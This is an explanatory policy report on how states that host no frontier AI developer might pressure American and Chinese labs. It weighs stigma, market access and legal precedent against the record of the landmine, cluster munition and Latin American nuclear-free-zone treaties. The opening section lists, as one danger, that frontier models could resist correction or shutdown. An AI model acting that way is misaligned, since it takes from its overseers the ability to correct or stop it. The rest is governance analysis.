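# Can states without AI labs drive safety norms for frontier developers?

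## Which states and companies are involved, and how one can press the other

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, every such company is based in the United States or China. People in nearly every country use their models and are exposed to the dangers. The models could resist correction or shutdown, automate cyberattacks, or help people develop biological or chemical weapons. The other 190 or so governments cannot license these companies and have no inspectors in their laboratories.

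Those governments can try to establish a safety norm, meaning a shared expectation about how a dangerous technology may be made, tested, sold or used. Only some safety norms are legally binding. Such attempts have a long history outside AI. Countries that made no landmines or nuclear weapons, and countries that received toxic waste, have tried to change the conduct of the producers, the states or companies that make the dangerous thing.

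### Frontier developers at the end of 2026

No official list of frontier developers exists, but there are two common ways to identify them. The simpler is to rank models by test scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index on 23 October 2026 with 58 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had 55. Another Anthropic model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, and Google is a short drive south.

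Meta, Amazon and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, are close behind in the United States. Moonshot's nearest rivals in China are DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Alibaba. The order changes from month to month. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, overtook the best models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

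Legislators tend to define frontier developers by the amount of computation used in training. California's law on large AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has heavier duties. A computation threshold is easy to write into law, but it is hard to check from abroad because few companies publish the figure. Capability is a better guide to which developers matter, and by that measure they are American and Chinese.

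Two companies elsewhere are borderline cases. Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, both train general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) placed both below California's computation threshold, using outside estimates as of 30 July. Mistral has since released a much bigger model, Large 4, which it reportedly trained for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). A rough calculation suggests that the company is still below the threshold. Each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. If Mistral got 40% of that for 60 days, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.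 Californian law also counts later fine-tuning, but that would have to multiply the total by five to reach the threshold.

Test scores also place Mistral behind the leading developers. Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in early October (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Yet it scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind models from four Chinese developers and twenty points below the model that led the index two weeks later. Mistral claims that Large 4 is, overall, among the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and that it surpasses frontier models in some domains, such as visual grounding.

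Cohere is growing with government help. In September it agreed to combine with the German company Aleph Alpha, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). In October the Canadian government took a $1.6 billion stake in Cohere, part of a financing round that the company says could reach $7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). However, five American companies will together spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI, according to the Brookings paper *Middle power AI agency* (2026). France and Canada therefore belong among the states without a frontier developer, though each has a national company to protect and may hesitate over rules that would also burden it.

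The United Kingdom is hard to classify for a different reason. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, has its head office in London, but its parent company is American. Schwab and colleagues count the UK as hosting no frontier developer, which seems right as long as the parent makes the decisions about money and releases.

### States without a frontier developer

A non-producer state is one that does not make the technology in question, which for AI means hosting no frontier developer. The term covers countries as different as Japan and Tuvalu, so it helps to sort these states by what they can contribute to a coalition.

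The companies and ministries of rich middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea, Germany, Britain, France and Canada, are valuable customers for AI producers. Middle powers also supply equipment and materials that the producers need. Brookings lists European lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), Japanese and Korean chip materials, and Korean high-bandwidth memory. China depends on foreign suppliers too. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) notes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon China uses, and argues that small groups of states could use such positions to bargain collectively.

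States without AI labs also depend on the developers, which weakens their position. In June 2026 a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. Any government that relies on these models for its hospitals or tax office learned that it could lose them overnight through a decision it had no part in.

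Large developing markets such as India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have many users, but each brings in less revenue than a user in Germany, so exclusion from one of these countries costs a developer little today. However, a company that expects most of its new customers to come from these countries has reason to stay on good terms with their regulators.

Small states have almost no market to withhold, but each has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as the United States and has standing to bring cases before international courts. A coalition will therefore want many small states if it needs votes, but can do without them if it needs buying power.

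### Norms on building and norms on use

Some safety norms concern how a developer builds a model, including what goes into the training data, which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, and how strong the safeguards must be before release. Others concern how people use the finished model, such as whether a court may draft judgments with it or a bank may use it to refuse loans. Schwab and colleagues illustrate why this difference matters with the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles once, in its home country, but the images can then appear wherever the model is available.

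States without AI labs can influence how models are used much more easily than how they are built. The hospitals, banks, courts and government offices that use the models are inside the country, and a regulator usually has authority over them already. A ministry can write a condition into a purchasing contract next month. To influence how a model is built, a state must change a decision inside a company in California or Beijing, often against the wishes of that company's own government. Rules on use are not enough on their own, though some writers conclude that non-producers should govern use and leave building alone. A rule on how British banks use a model does not protect them from a criminal elsewhere who uses the same model to attack them.

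Open-weight models make the building norms both more important and harder to spread. Once a developer has published the weights, no government can recall the copies, so any safeguards must be built in before release. The gap between closed and open models is also short. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. With that gap, if a coalition won over only the American companies, its safeguards would cover a given level of capability for about two months before a downloadable Chinese model reached the same level without them. The true interval may be somewhat longer because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may reach a score privately before they release anything.

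### Stigma

Stigma exerts pressure by making a weapon, product or practice shameful to make, own, finance or use. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the standard account of how this happens between states. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first take a practice that governments regard as normal, frame it as an outrage, and persuade some governments by argument. Once enough governments have joined to reach a tipping point, others follow with far less persuasion because they want to look legitimate and keep their standing among their peers. Finally, the norm becomes habit and officials stop debating it.

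Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of all states, which today would be about 65. They added that it also matters which states join, because the norm fails in its purpose without certain critical states. For landmines, they wrote, a country that neither made nor used them would not have been critical. A coalition might therefore collect 65 signatures, or 120, without one from a critical state. For frontier AI, the critical states are the United States and China.

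Stigma can hurt a company even if its government has signed no agreement. Pension funds may drop its shares, banks may charge it more for credit, and sought-after researchers may take jobs elsewhere. This reach beyond the coalition's borders is the method's great attraction. But the target must be something people can readily see as shameful. Few people will come to see a general-purpose model as disgraceful because, unlike a landmine, which has one function, it helps students with algebra as well as helping fraudsters. A narrow practice, such as releasing a model without testing whether it helps people make pathogens, is a more promising target.

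### Market access

Here the pressure comes from making permission to sell or operate in a country depend on conditions. The company's choice comes down to a comparison. It complies when

p × L > C

where L is the profit it would lose if shut out, p is the probability that the state would really carry out the threat and keep to it, and C is the cost of meeting the condition, including any delay to its products.

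In a hypothetical case, a group of similar countries wants three months of independent safety testing before each major release, which would cost the developer $400 million a year. The developer makes $200 million a year in profit from each country and thinks there is an even chance that a threatened exclusion would go ahead. One country acting alone threatens an expected loss of $100 million a year, so the developer will take the risk. If several countries accept the same test, each adds $100 million to the expected loss, while the cost of testing stays the same because the developer tests each release only once. With n countries, the developer complies when n > C / (p × L), where C is the yearly cost of testing, p is the chance of exclusion and L is the yearly profit from each country. Here the threshold is 400 / (0.5 × 200) = 4, so at least five countries are needed.

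| Who makes the demand | p | Expected loss ($m) | Cost of compliance ($m) | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 0.5 | 100 | 400 | refuses |
| Five states, one shared test | 0.5 | 500 | 400 | complies |
| Five states, one shared test, unity in doubt | 0.3 | 300 | 400 | refuses |
| Five states, five different tests at $250m each | 0.5 | 500 | 1,250 | refuses |

The example also shows how such a coalition fails. If it has exactly five members, the developer can bring it below the threshold by persuading one to leave with the offer of a data centre. Each member is tempted to leave even without such an offer, since a safer model would reach its citizens whether or not it had joined.

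Much depends on p. The producer's government can lower p by threatening the coalition in turn. Brookings expects Washington to consider licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. Cheap substitutes raise p. A country that bars one closed American model can use a Chinese open-weight model that is nearly as good, so the ban harms its own citizens less and the threat is more credible. Downloadable models therefore give a government more leverage over any single company, even though they weaken norms on building models.

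The inequality also covers a threat to withhold supplies, if L stands for the damage from missing parts. Brookings advises against using chip machinery and memory this way because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers most need to avoid. It is more favourable to using market access as leverage, since access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. It is uncertain whether such a change reaches the model itself, because a company may follow one market's rules only in that market and leave the product unchanged elsewhere.

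### Legal precedent

A ruling, an opinion or a treaty text can exert pressure because later courts and governments rely on it. Someone first has to bring the question to a court. A citizen may sue a developer in a national court, a state may take another state to an international one, or the UN General Assembly may ask for an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding statement of the law. The court then states a rule, and judges, regulators and treaty drafters elsewhere cite it. Eventually the developer expects to lose the next case and changes its conduct before anyone files it.

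The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear such a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgment binds only them. A producer state can often avoid a case by not accepting jurisdiction. The General Assembly can instead vote to request an advisory opinion, and no state can veto the request, but the opinion is not binding. Precedents have influence almost entirely because others choose to follow them, which happens slowly and outside any coalition's control.

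Imitation can still bring international standards into the law of a state that has AI labs. The Californian statute in AGORA requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they take account of international standards. State officials must also review the definition of a frontier developer by January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account the thresholds in international standards. States without AI labs sit on the bodies that write these standards. Developers and officials only have to consider the standards, but the statute applies in the state where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters.

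### How to tell whether a coalition had influence

In every case, from landmines to AI, the evidence has to cover what the producer did before and after the coalition acted, what else could explain any change, and whether it lasted.

It is easy to misjudge what developers were already doing before a government acted. When California passed its law in 2025, the legislators recorded that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A government that required such a framework a year later would find most of them in compliance on the first day, and could take credit for something it had not caused.

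Other possible explanations for a product change include orders from the producer's own government, lawsuits at home, pressure from competitors, and the product no longer being useful. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 removed two leading models from every market in the world, without any involvement from a foreign coalition. If a company changes its product only inside the coalition's territory, the coalition very probably caused the change, though people elsewhere gain nothing from it. A worldwide change is far more valuable but harder to attribute, so it requires better evidence, such as internal documents, the company's stated reasons or close timing.

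A promise that requires no sacrifice when a producer makes it is weak evidence that the producer will keep it for long. The better test comes later, when a war, a new rival or the chance of a large profit makes the old practice attractive again.

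## Landmines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or catches a tripwire, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and then lie in the ground like mines. Coalitions of mostly small and middle-sized states banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, while the largest military powers stayed out.

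These coalitions included both producers and non-producers. More than fifty states had manufactured anti-personnel mines at some time, and Italy, Belgium and South Africa had exported them. The treaties therefore had to make members give up their own weapons and also change the behaviour of the United States, Russia and China, which had not joined. Only the second task resembles the one that states without AI labs face.

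### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. A review conference in 1995 and 1996 produced modest rules. Mines had to be detectable, and those laid outside fenced and marked fields had to destroy or deactivate themselves. Armies could delay the main changes for nine years. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which six non-governmental organisations had founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban. So did the International Committee of the Red Cross, which rarely campaigns in public but did so this time.

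In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. He closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Austria wrote the draft. Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, and a South African diplomat, Jacob Selebi, chaired them.

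The outcome depended on rules that the CCW did not have. Governments had to accept the aim of a total ban before they could participate fully, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes over the text. At the Oslo negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines. Under consensus rules, the other governments would have had to grant these requests or leave without a treaty. In Oslo, the United States could not find enough support, and President Clinton declined to sign.

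On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force in March 1999. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they cannot opt out of individual articles.

The coalition got a strict rule by negotiating outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but it gave up any hope of binding the biggest producers. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out. Canada and its partners were betting that a clear ban with many members would influence those states more than a weak rule they had accepted.

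### The same method for cluster munitions

In the summer of 2006 Israel fired up to four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, by the UN's estimate, most of them in the last three days of the war. That November a CCW review conference declined to open negotiations on a ban, and Norway invited willing governments to Oslo instead. Campaigners had been organised since 2003, when 85 organisations from nearly 50 countries launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2023*. After fifteen months of meetings, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

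More producers took part this time, and some changed their position during the talks. The British government arrived in Dublin hoping to keep two of its cluster weapons and gave up both before the end. The coalition also made concessions. Members may fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions. The ban exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself. That exemption allowed France, Germany and Sweden to keep their modern anti-tank shells.

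The coalition kept its seats in the CCW. In 2011 the United States proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states objected that it would legitimize the use of the rest, and the proposal failed because the CCW required consensus. Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban later moved their negotiations out of a consensus forum in the same way, and some governments now want to do this for autonomous weapons.

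### What non-members did afterwards

Researchers for the two campaigns publish the annual Landmine Monitor and Cluster Munition Monitor, the main sources of figures on both weapons. The numbers below come from the 2026 editions, as reported by Global Rift, ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
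|---|---|---|
| Member states | 162 | 112 |
| Countries that have destroyed their stocks | 94 | 42 |
| Weapons destroyed | more than 55 million | 1.49 million, holding 179 million submunitions |
| States that used the weapon in the latest reporting year | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other explosive remnants | 1,063 |

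Ukraine is the only state in the table that used a weapon while a party to the treaty that bans it, the Mine Ban Treaty.

The trade in mines changed most, though much of the change came before the treaty. The US Congress halted American exports in 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation, and Russia, China and Israel announced full or partial moratoria between 1994 and 1996. American legislators and campaigners deserve the credit for the American halt. The coalition probably helped it last, since no US government exported mines again until 2024. The treaty also stopped most of the world's armies from buying mines, so a producer that wanted to resume exports had few reputable buyers left.

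Production also fell sharply. Fifty-odd states once made anti-personnel mines. The 2024 edition of Landmine Monitor listed twelve that still did or reserved the right to, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and South Korea. The United States last made them in 1997. Most of the countries that stopped are treaty members.

The record on use is weaker. Global Rift credits the treaty with a norm that reached beyond its members, and says that the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. This fairly describes the United States, which has not laid them on any scale since the 1991 Gulf War, but it overstates the restraint of Russia, which used mines in Chechnya, and India, which laid roughly two million along its border with Pakistan during a military stand-off in 2001–2002. Recorded casualties fell to about 3,500 in 2013 and have since nearly doubled. Myanmar alone had 1,891 in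 2025, and ABC News lists twelve countries where armed groups newly laid mines. These groups are outside the diplomatic system, so they have no standing among governments to lose.

States' conduct on cluster munitions has closely matched whether they joined the convention banning them. UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had stopped making the weapons and that all but Argentina now belong to the convention. Mines Action Canada (2026) found no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state after it joined. Self-selection explains part of this pattern, because the countries that least want a weapon are the first to renounce it. But Britain, France and Germany gave up large stockpiles and domestic production.

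There is little sign of restraint in production outside the convention. Eighteen countries that have not joined make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Of these, Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists nine with evidence of production in the latest reporting year. Two of the nine, Poland and Romania, are members of the European Union, where most governments have joined the ban.

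The number of people killed or injured by cluster munitions rose by nearly 240% in 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026). Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 1,063 casualties. The annual total therefore depends heavily on one war between two non-members and is weak evidence of how well the norm is working elsewhere.

### Textron and the end of American cluster bomb production

By 2016, Textron, the conglomerate that makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, was the last American maker of cluster bombs. Its CBU-105 released 40 small warheads that used sensors to find vehicles. Warheads that found no target were supposed to destroy themselves or deactivate, and Textron said that fewer than one in a hundred would remain dangerous. The convention bans the bomb anyway because its warheads are too numerous and too light to qualify for the exemption.

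Investors had been putting pressure on Textron for years. Norway's government pension fund, one of the largest shareholders in the world, excluded the company around the start of 2009. Belgium and several other countries passed laws against financing makers of cluster munitions, and the Dutch peace organisation PAX published lists of the banks and funds that still did so. Yet in June 2016 PAX counted 158 financial institutions with $28 billion invested in seven producers. Textron could raise money without difficulty, and exclusion did not stop it from winning a $641 million contract in 2013 to make 1,300 cluster bombs for Saudi Arabia.

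The US military stopped buying new cluster munitions in 2007, so Textron depended on foreign sales, each of which needed approval from the executive branch and Congress. From 2015 Saudi Arabia used Textron's CBU-105 in Yemen, where investigators photographed unexploded warheads that should have destroyed themselves. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia. Three months later Textron announced that it would end production, citing low orders and a political climate that made export approvals hard to get.

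The timing suggests that lost sales were the immediate cause, but stigma had helped to cause the loss. Most of America's NATO allies had joined the convention and could not buy the bomb, so there were few possible customers. The suspension followed an outcry over civilian casualties, and a weapon that more than a hundred states had renounced was harder to defend in Washington than an ordinary bomb.

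Investor exclusion was probably a minor factor that made the decision easier. Textron's revenue was about $13.4 billion in 2015. If the company delivered the Saudi order over three years, the order brought in about $214 million a year, or 1.6% of that revenue. Once further orders looked unlikely, Textron had very little reason to accept the bad publicity and the loss of potential shareholders. A firm that made only munitions would have faced a much harder choice, and a state-owned arms maker has no outside shareholders to worry about.

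The US military found another supplier of cluster munitions after stigma led Textron to stop making them. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, and Mines Action Canada reports that the contract restarted production in Israel.

### Stigma or modest military value

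The political scientist Richard Price gave the best-known account of the landmine campaign in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He asked how organisations without armies or votes could change national security policy. Among the techniques he described, campaigners gathered casualty figures that governments had never collected. They also used what Price called grafting, connecting mines to the older, widely accepted rule that soldiers must distinguish between combatants and civilians, and to the taboo on chemical weapons.

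The campaigners then shifted the burden of proof. Before the campaign, advocates of restricting mines had to show that they did more harm than good. By 1997, defence ministries had to explain why they needed a weapon that maimed children, and many had no strong argument ready. Price's account explains why governments that had thought little about mines gave them up so quickly. It is less helpful for understanding governments that did have an argument for mines, such as the United States, which planned to use them to defend South Korea.

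Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) compares the Mine Ban Treaty with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia and China have also not joined. Bower argues that a treaty with many members affects the states outside it, even though it does not bind them, because it creates a written standard for judging their conduct and a yearly meeting where other governments discuss it. A non-member can conform without signing, explain why it will not, or accept some damage to its reputation. Bower found that several non-members had partly conformed on mines by limiting exports, attending meetings as observers, and saying that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aim.

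The obvious objection is that anti-personnel mines were easy to give up. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts concluded that they had rarely made much difference to the outcome. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, told Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. Armies also had substitutes, since the treaty allows anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier sets off by hand. If anti-personnel mines were worth so little, the great powers may have cut back on them simply because they did not need them.

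Campaigners find this hard to answer because they make the same argument. Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmines can no longer stop an enemy* (2025) calls renewed mine-laying militarily ineffective, and Handicap International's *Landminen im Faktencheck* (2026) disputes that mines are indispensable for guarding borders. The case for banning a weapon is stronger when the weapon is less useful, but the ban is then weaker evidence that stigma can restrain a state that badly wants something.

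The 2003 Iraq war offers a partial test of whether treaty bans influence American conduct. The United States had moved anti-personnel mines to the region but did not use them. *Off Target* (2003), a Human Rights Watch investigation, reported that American and British forces used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions in the same campaign. Both weapons leave behind explosives that kill civilians, but at that time a treaty banned only the mines. Since the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, the only confirmed American use of them has been a missile strike in Yemen in 2009, although there are unconfirmed reports of use in Iran in 2026.

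Military need explains much of both the contrast before 2008 and the change afterwards, which supporters of the stigma theory can cite as evidence. An army advancing on Baghdad has little use for minefields but plenty for weapons that hit spread-out troops, and the United States rarely faced massed forces in its later wars against insurgents. Stigma probably made the difference in decisions where the military gain was small, but nothing in the record before 2022 shows it outweighing a large one. A norm on frontier AI would often have to outweigh large expected gains, because governments and companies expect a great deal from the most capable models.

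### The treaties in wartime

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a long artillery war in which landmines and cluster munitions had obvious uses. Four days into the invasion, the White House press secretary said that Russian use of cluster munitions, if confirmed, could be a war crime. In July 2023, with Ukraine short of ordinary shells, President Biden approved the first transfer of American cluster munitions. The United States had made at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Britain, Canada and Spain restated their opposition to the weapons but did not penalise the United States.

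Biden then approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines in November 2024 to Ukraine, which, unlike the United States, belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty. The announcement coincided with the treaty's five-yearly review conference in Cambodia, where survivors protested (Human Rights Watch, 2025). American officials stressed that the mines ran on batteries and would stop working within weeks. This fits Price's theory, which predicts that a government will feel obliged to justify breaking a norm it still takes seriously, although the mines were still laid.

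Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the first by any state, took effect in March 2025. Forty-seven countries condemned it. Lithuania was the only state to leave because Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined.

The three Baltic states completed their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the Baltic withdrawals as part of the largest exodus from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

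Two of these governments, Poland and Finland, now plan to manufacture millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Poland wants to be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours, according to the Counter-IED Report. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012 and now plans to acquire a million new ones. Overton warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026) that the purchase could reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

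Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A member may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to prevent members from leaving during a war. Ukraine has instead told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty until the war ends. Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty does not permit suspension, as Global Rift notes. Ukraine has continued to use mines despite the clause and the criticism.

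These departures are serious, but they have not spread beyond Russia's neighbourhood. The treaty had 166 members in 2025 and now has 162, after losing five and gaining Lebanon. Norway, which borders Russia, has stayed in, perhaps because it helped to create the treaty or because its military position in the far north is different from Poland's. The withdrawals matter despite their small number, because the promise had never been hard for most members to keep, and several of those that came to see a serious danger of invasion by Russia decided that they wanted the weapon back.

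At the end of 2026 the United States is outside both treaties and less interested in appearing to respect them than it was ten years ago. Its policy on mines has reversed with almost every change of president, which suggests that the norm has a weak hold on American policy. Barack Obama restricted their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. *The Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to drop Biden's limits in December 2025.

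American policy on cluster munitions has moved the same way. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the convention, and in December 2025, 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not members of the convention. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time, and Russia cast the only other vote against. The 2026 Monitor also found evidence that the United States intends to make cluster munitions again.

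In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. Turkish, American and Bulgarian companies would handle the delivery, according to Handicap International. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, which forbids members to help anyone transfer the weapons.

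## Nuclear weapons: regional zones and the 2017 ban treaty

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most regard them as their main protection against attack. Coalitions of states without nuclear weapons have made two notable attempts to change the nuclear powers' behaviour. In 1967 Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region by treaty and asked the nuclear powers to promise never to use them against the treaty's members. The five powers that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all eventually agreed. Fifty years later, 122 states voted for a treaty that would require every nuclear power to disarm, but no nuclear power has joined it.

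### How Latin America obtained the promise

Costa Rica proposed a regional arms agreement in 1958, according to *Tlatelolco Treaty*, a history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Little came of it until the autumn of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, Brazil put a resolution for a nuclear-free zone before the UN General Assembly. Cuba said it would agree only if the zone included Puerto Rico and the Panama Canal Zone and the United States gave up its base at Guantanamo. The Assembly did not vote on the resolution that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

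Mexico then took the lead. In April 1963 the presidents of Mexico, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Ecuador announced that they were ready to sign an agreement. Governments signed the treaty on 14 February 1967 in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City, less than five years after the crisis. Members may not test, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or let anyone else station them on their territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear sites. All 33 states in the region now belong, though Cuba did not ratify until 2002.

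*How Latin America helped drive nuclear non-proliferation* (Rodriguez and Mendenhall, 2022) reports that the negotiators knew an agreement among states without nuclear weapons would not remove the danger. They therefore attached Additional Protocol II for the nuclear powers. A power that ratifies it is legally bound to respect the zone, not to contribute to violations, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. Britain ratified in December 1969, the United States in May 1971, France in March 1974, China in June 1974 and the Soviet Union in January 1979.

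### What the powers gained and what they kept

In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State* (1970), Richardson asked the Pentagon to support ratification and enclosed a memorandum on the benefits. The treaty obliged Latin American governments to keep Soviet missiles out and set up inspections that might detect them. It also covered several countries that had not yet joined the NPT. The promise seemed to restrict the United States very little, since officials found it difficult to imagine wanting to use nuclear weapons against a Latin American state that kept to the treaty.

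Diplomatic pressure affected the timing. Mexico and its partners had told Washington they would propose a critical resolution at the next General Assembly if the United States failed to ratify that year. Richardson's memorandum noted that ratification would shift the blame to Moscow. This is a modest example of the effect of stigma, because the US government already saw little reason to refuse and hurried to avoid embarrassment in front of its allies.

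The United States kept the freedom to move nuclear weapons through the region by sea and air, which it did care about. Argentina had wanted to ban transit, but the negotiators let each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft. In 1969 Mexico sent the United States a note asking for an assurance that it would not request port visits for ships carrying nuclear weapons. American naval vessels were making about 60 visits a year. The two governments agreed that the United States would not answer the note and would keep requesting visits.

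Rodriguez and Mendenhall argue that omitting transit was a strategic choice. Latin American governments disagreed about it, so they set the issue aside to stay united and took it up later in the negotiations on the law of the sea. The American papers show that Washington had also insisted on free transit from the start. Both accounts can be true, but the later negotiations did not produce a clear restriction on transit either. The resulting rules were vague enough for governments to justify both permitting and restricting the passage of nuclear weapons.

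The powers also attached declarations when they signed or ratified. The United States said that an attack by a member with a nuclear power's help would be incompatible with the member's obligations and would free the United States from its promise. Britain reserved a similar right. The Soviet Union objected that transit was incompatible with members' non-nuclear status, and the United States replied that this changed nobody's legal rights, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassies*. Members have been asking the powers to withdraw such declarations for years. The most recent request in NTI's record was in November 2022.

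### A cheap promise that grew

If the United States never expected to use nuclear weapons against Latin America, Protocol II changed little about its conduct. Protocol I, under which outside states apply the treaty to their own territories in the region, is better evidence of influence. In 1970 American officials wanted Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands left out of any nuclear-free zone and did not expect to sign. President Carter signed in 1977 and President Reagan ratified in 1981, with both territories and Guantanamo covered. Carter's interest in arms control helped, but he could not have signed without the protocol the coalition had written ten years earlier.

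Something similar happened with a clause that extends the zone far into the Atlantic and Pacific. Richardson's memorandum advised ignoring it because it would take effect only if China, Cuba and the United States all ratified the relevant documents, which seemed extremely unlikely. All three had ratified them by October 2002. The clause had little practical effect at sea because freedom of transit survived, but the powers had made a wider commitment than they expected.

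The commitment has been tested in war once, in 1982, when Britain sent warships carrying nuclear depth charges to the Falkland Islands. Its Ministry of Defence acknowledged this in 2003. Argentina had not ratified the treaty, so Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons did not protect it. Protocol I did cover the islands, but the ministry said the ships had kept the weapons outside the islands' territorial waters. Britain therefore kept its promise as written, though nuclear weapons would have been of little use to it in that war. Stricker doubts in *Containing the Bomb* that such pledges would necessarily hold under greater strain.

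### Africa and the later zones

African governments called for their own zone after France tested nuclear weapons in the Sahara in 1960. South Africa's secret bomb programme blocked this for decades. After South Africa dismantled its six bombs, African states opened the Treaty of Pelindaba for signature in Cairo in April 1996. Its first protocol commits the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members, as they had already promised Latin America. Its second forbids them to test in Africa. France, China, Britain and Russia ratified both protocols. The United States signed them on the first day, but the Senate did not receive them until 2011 and has not approved them.

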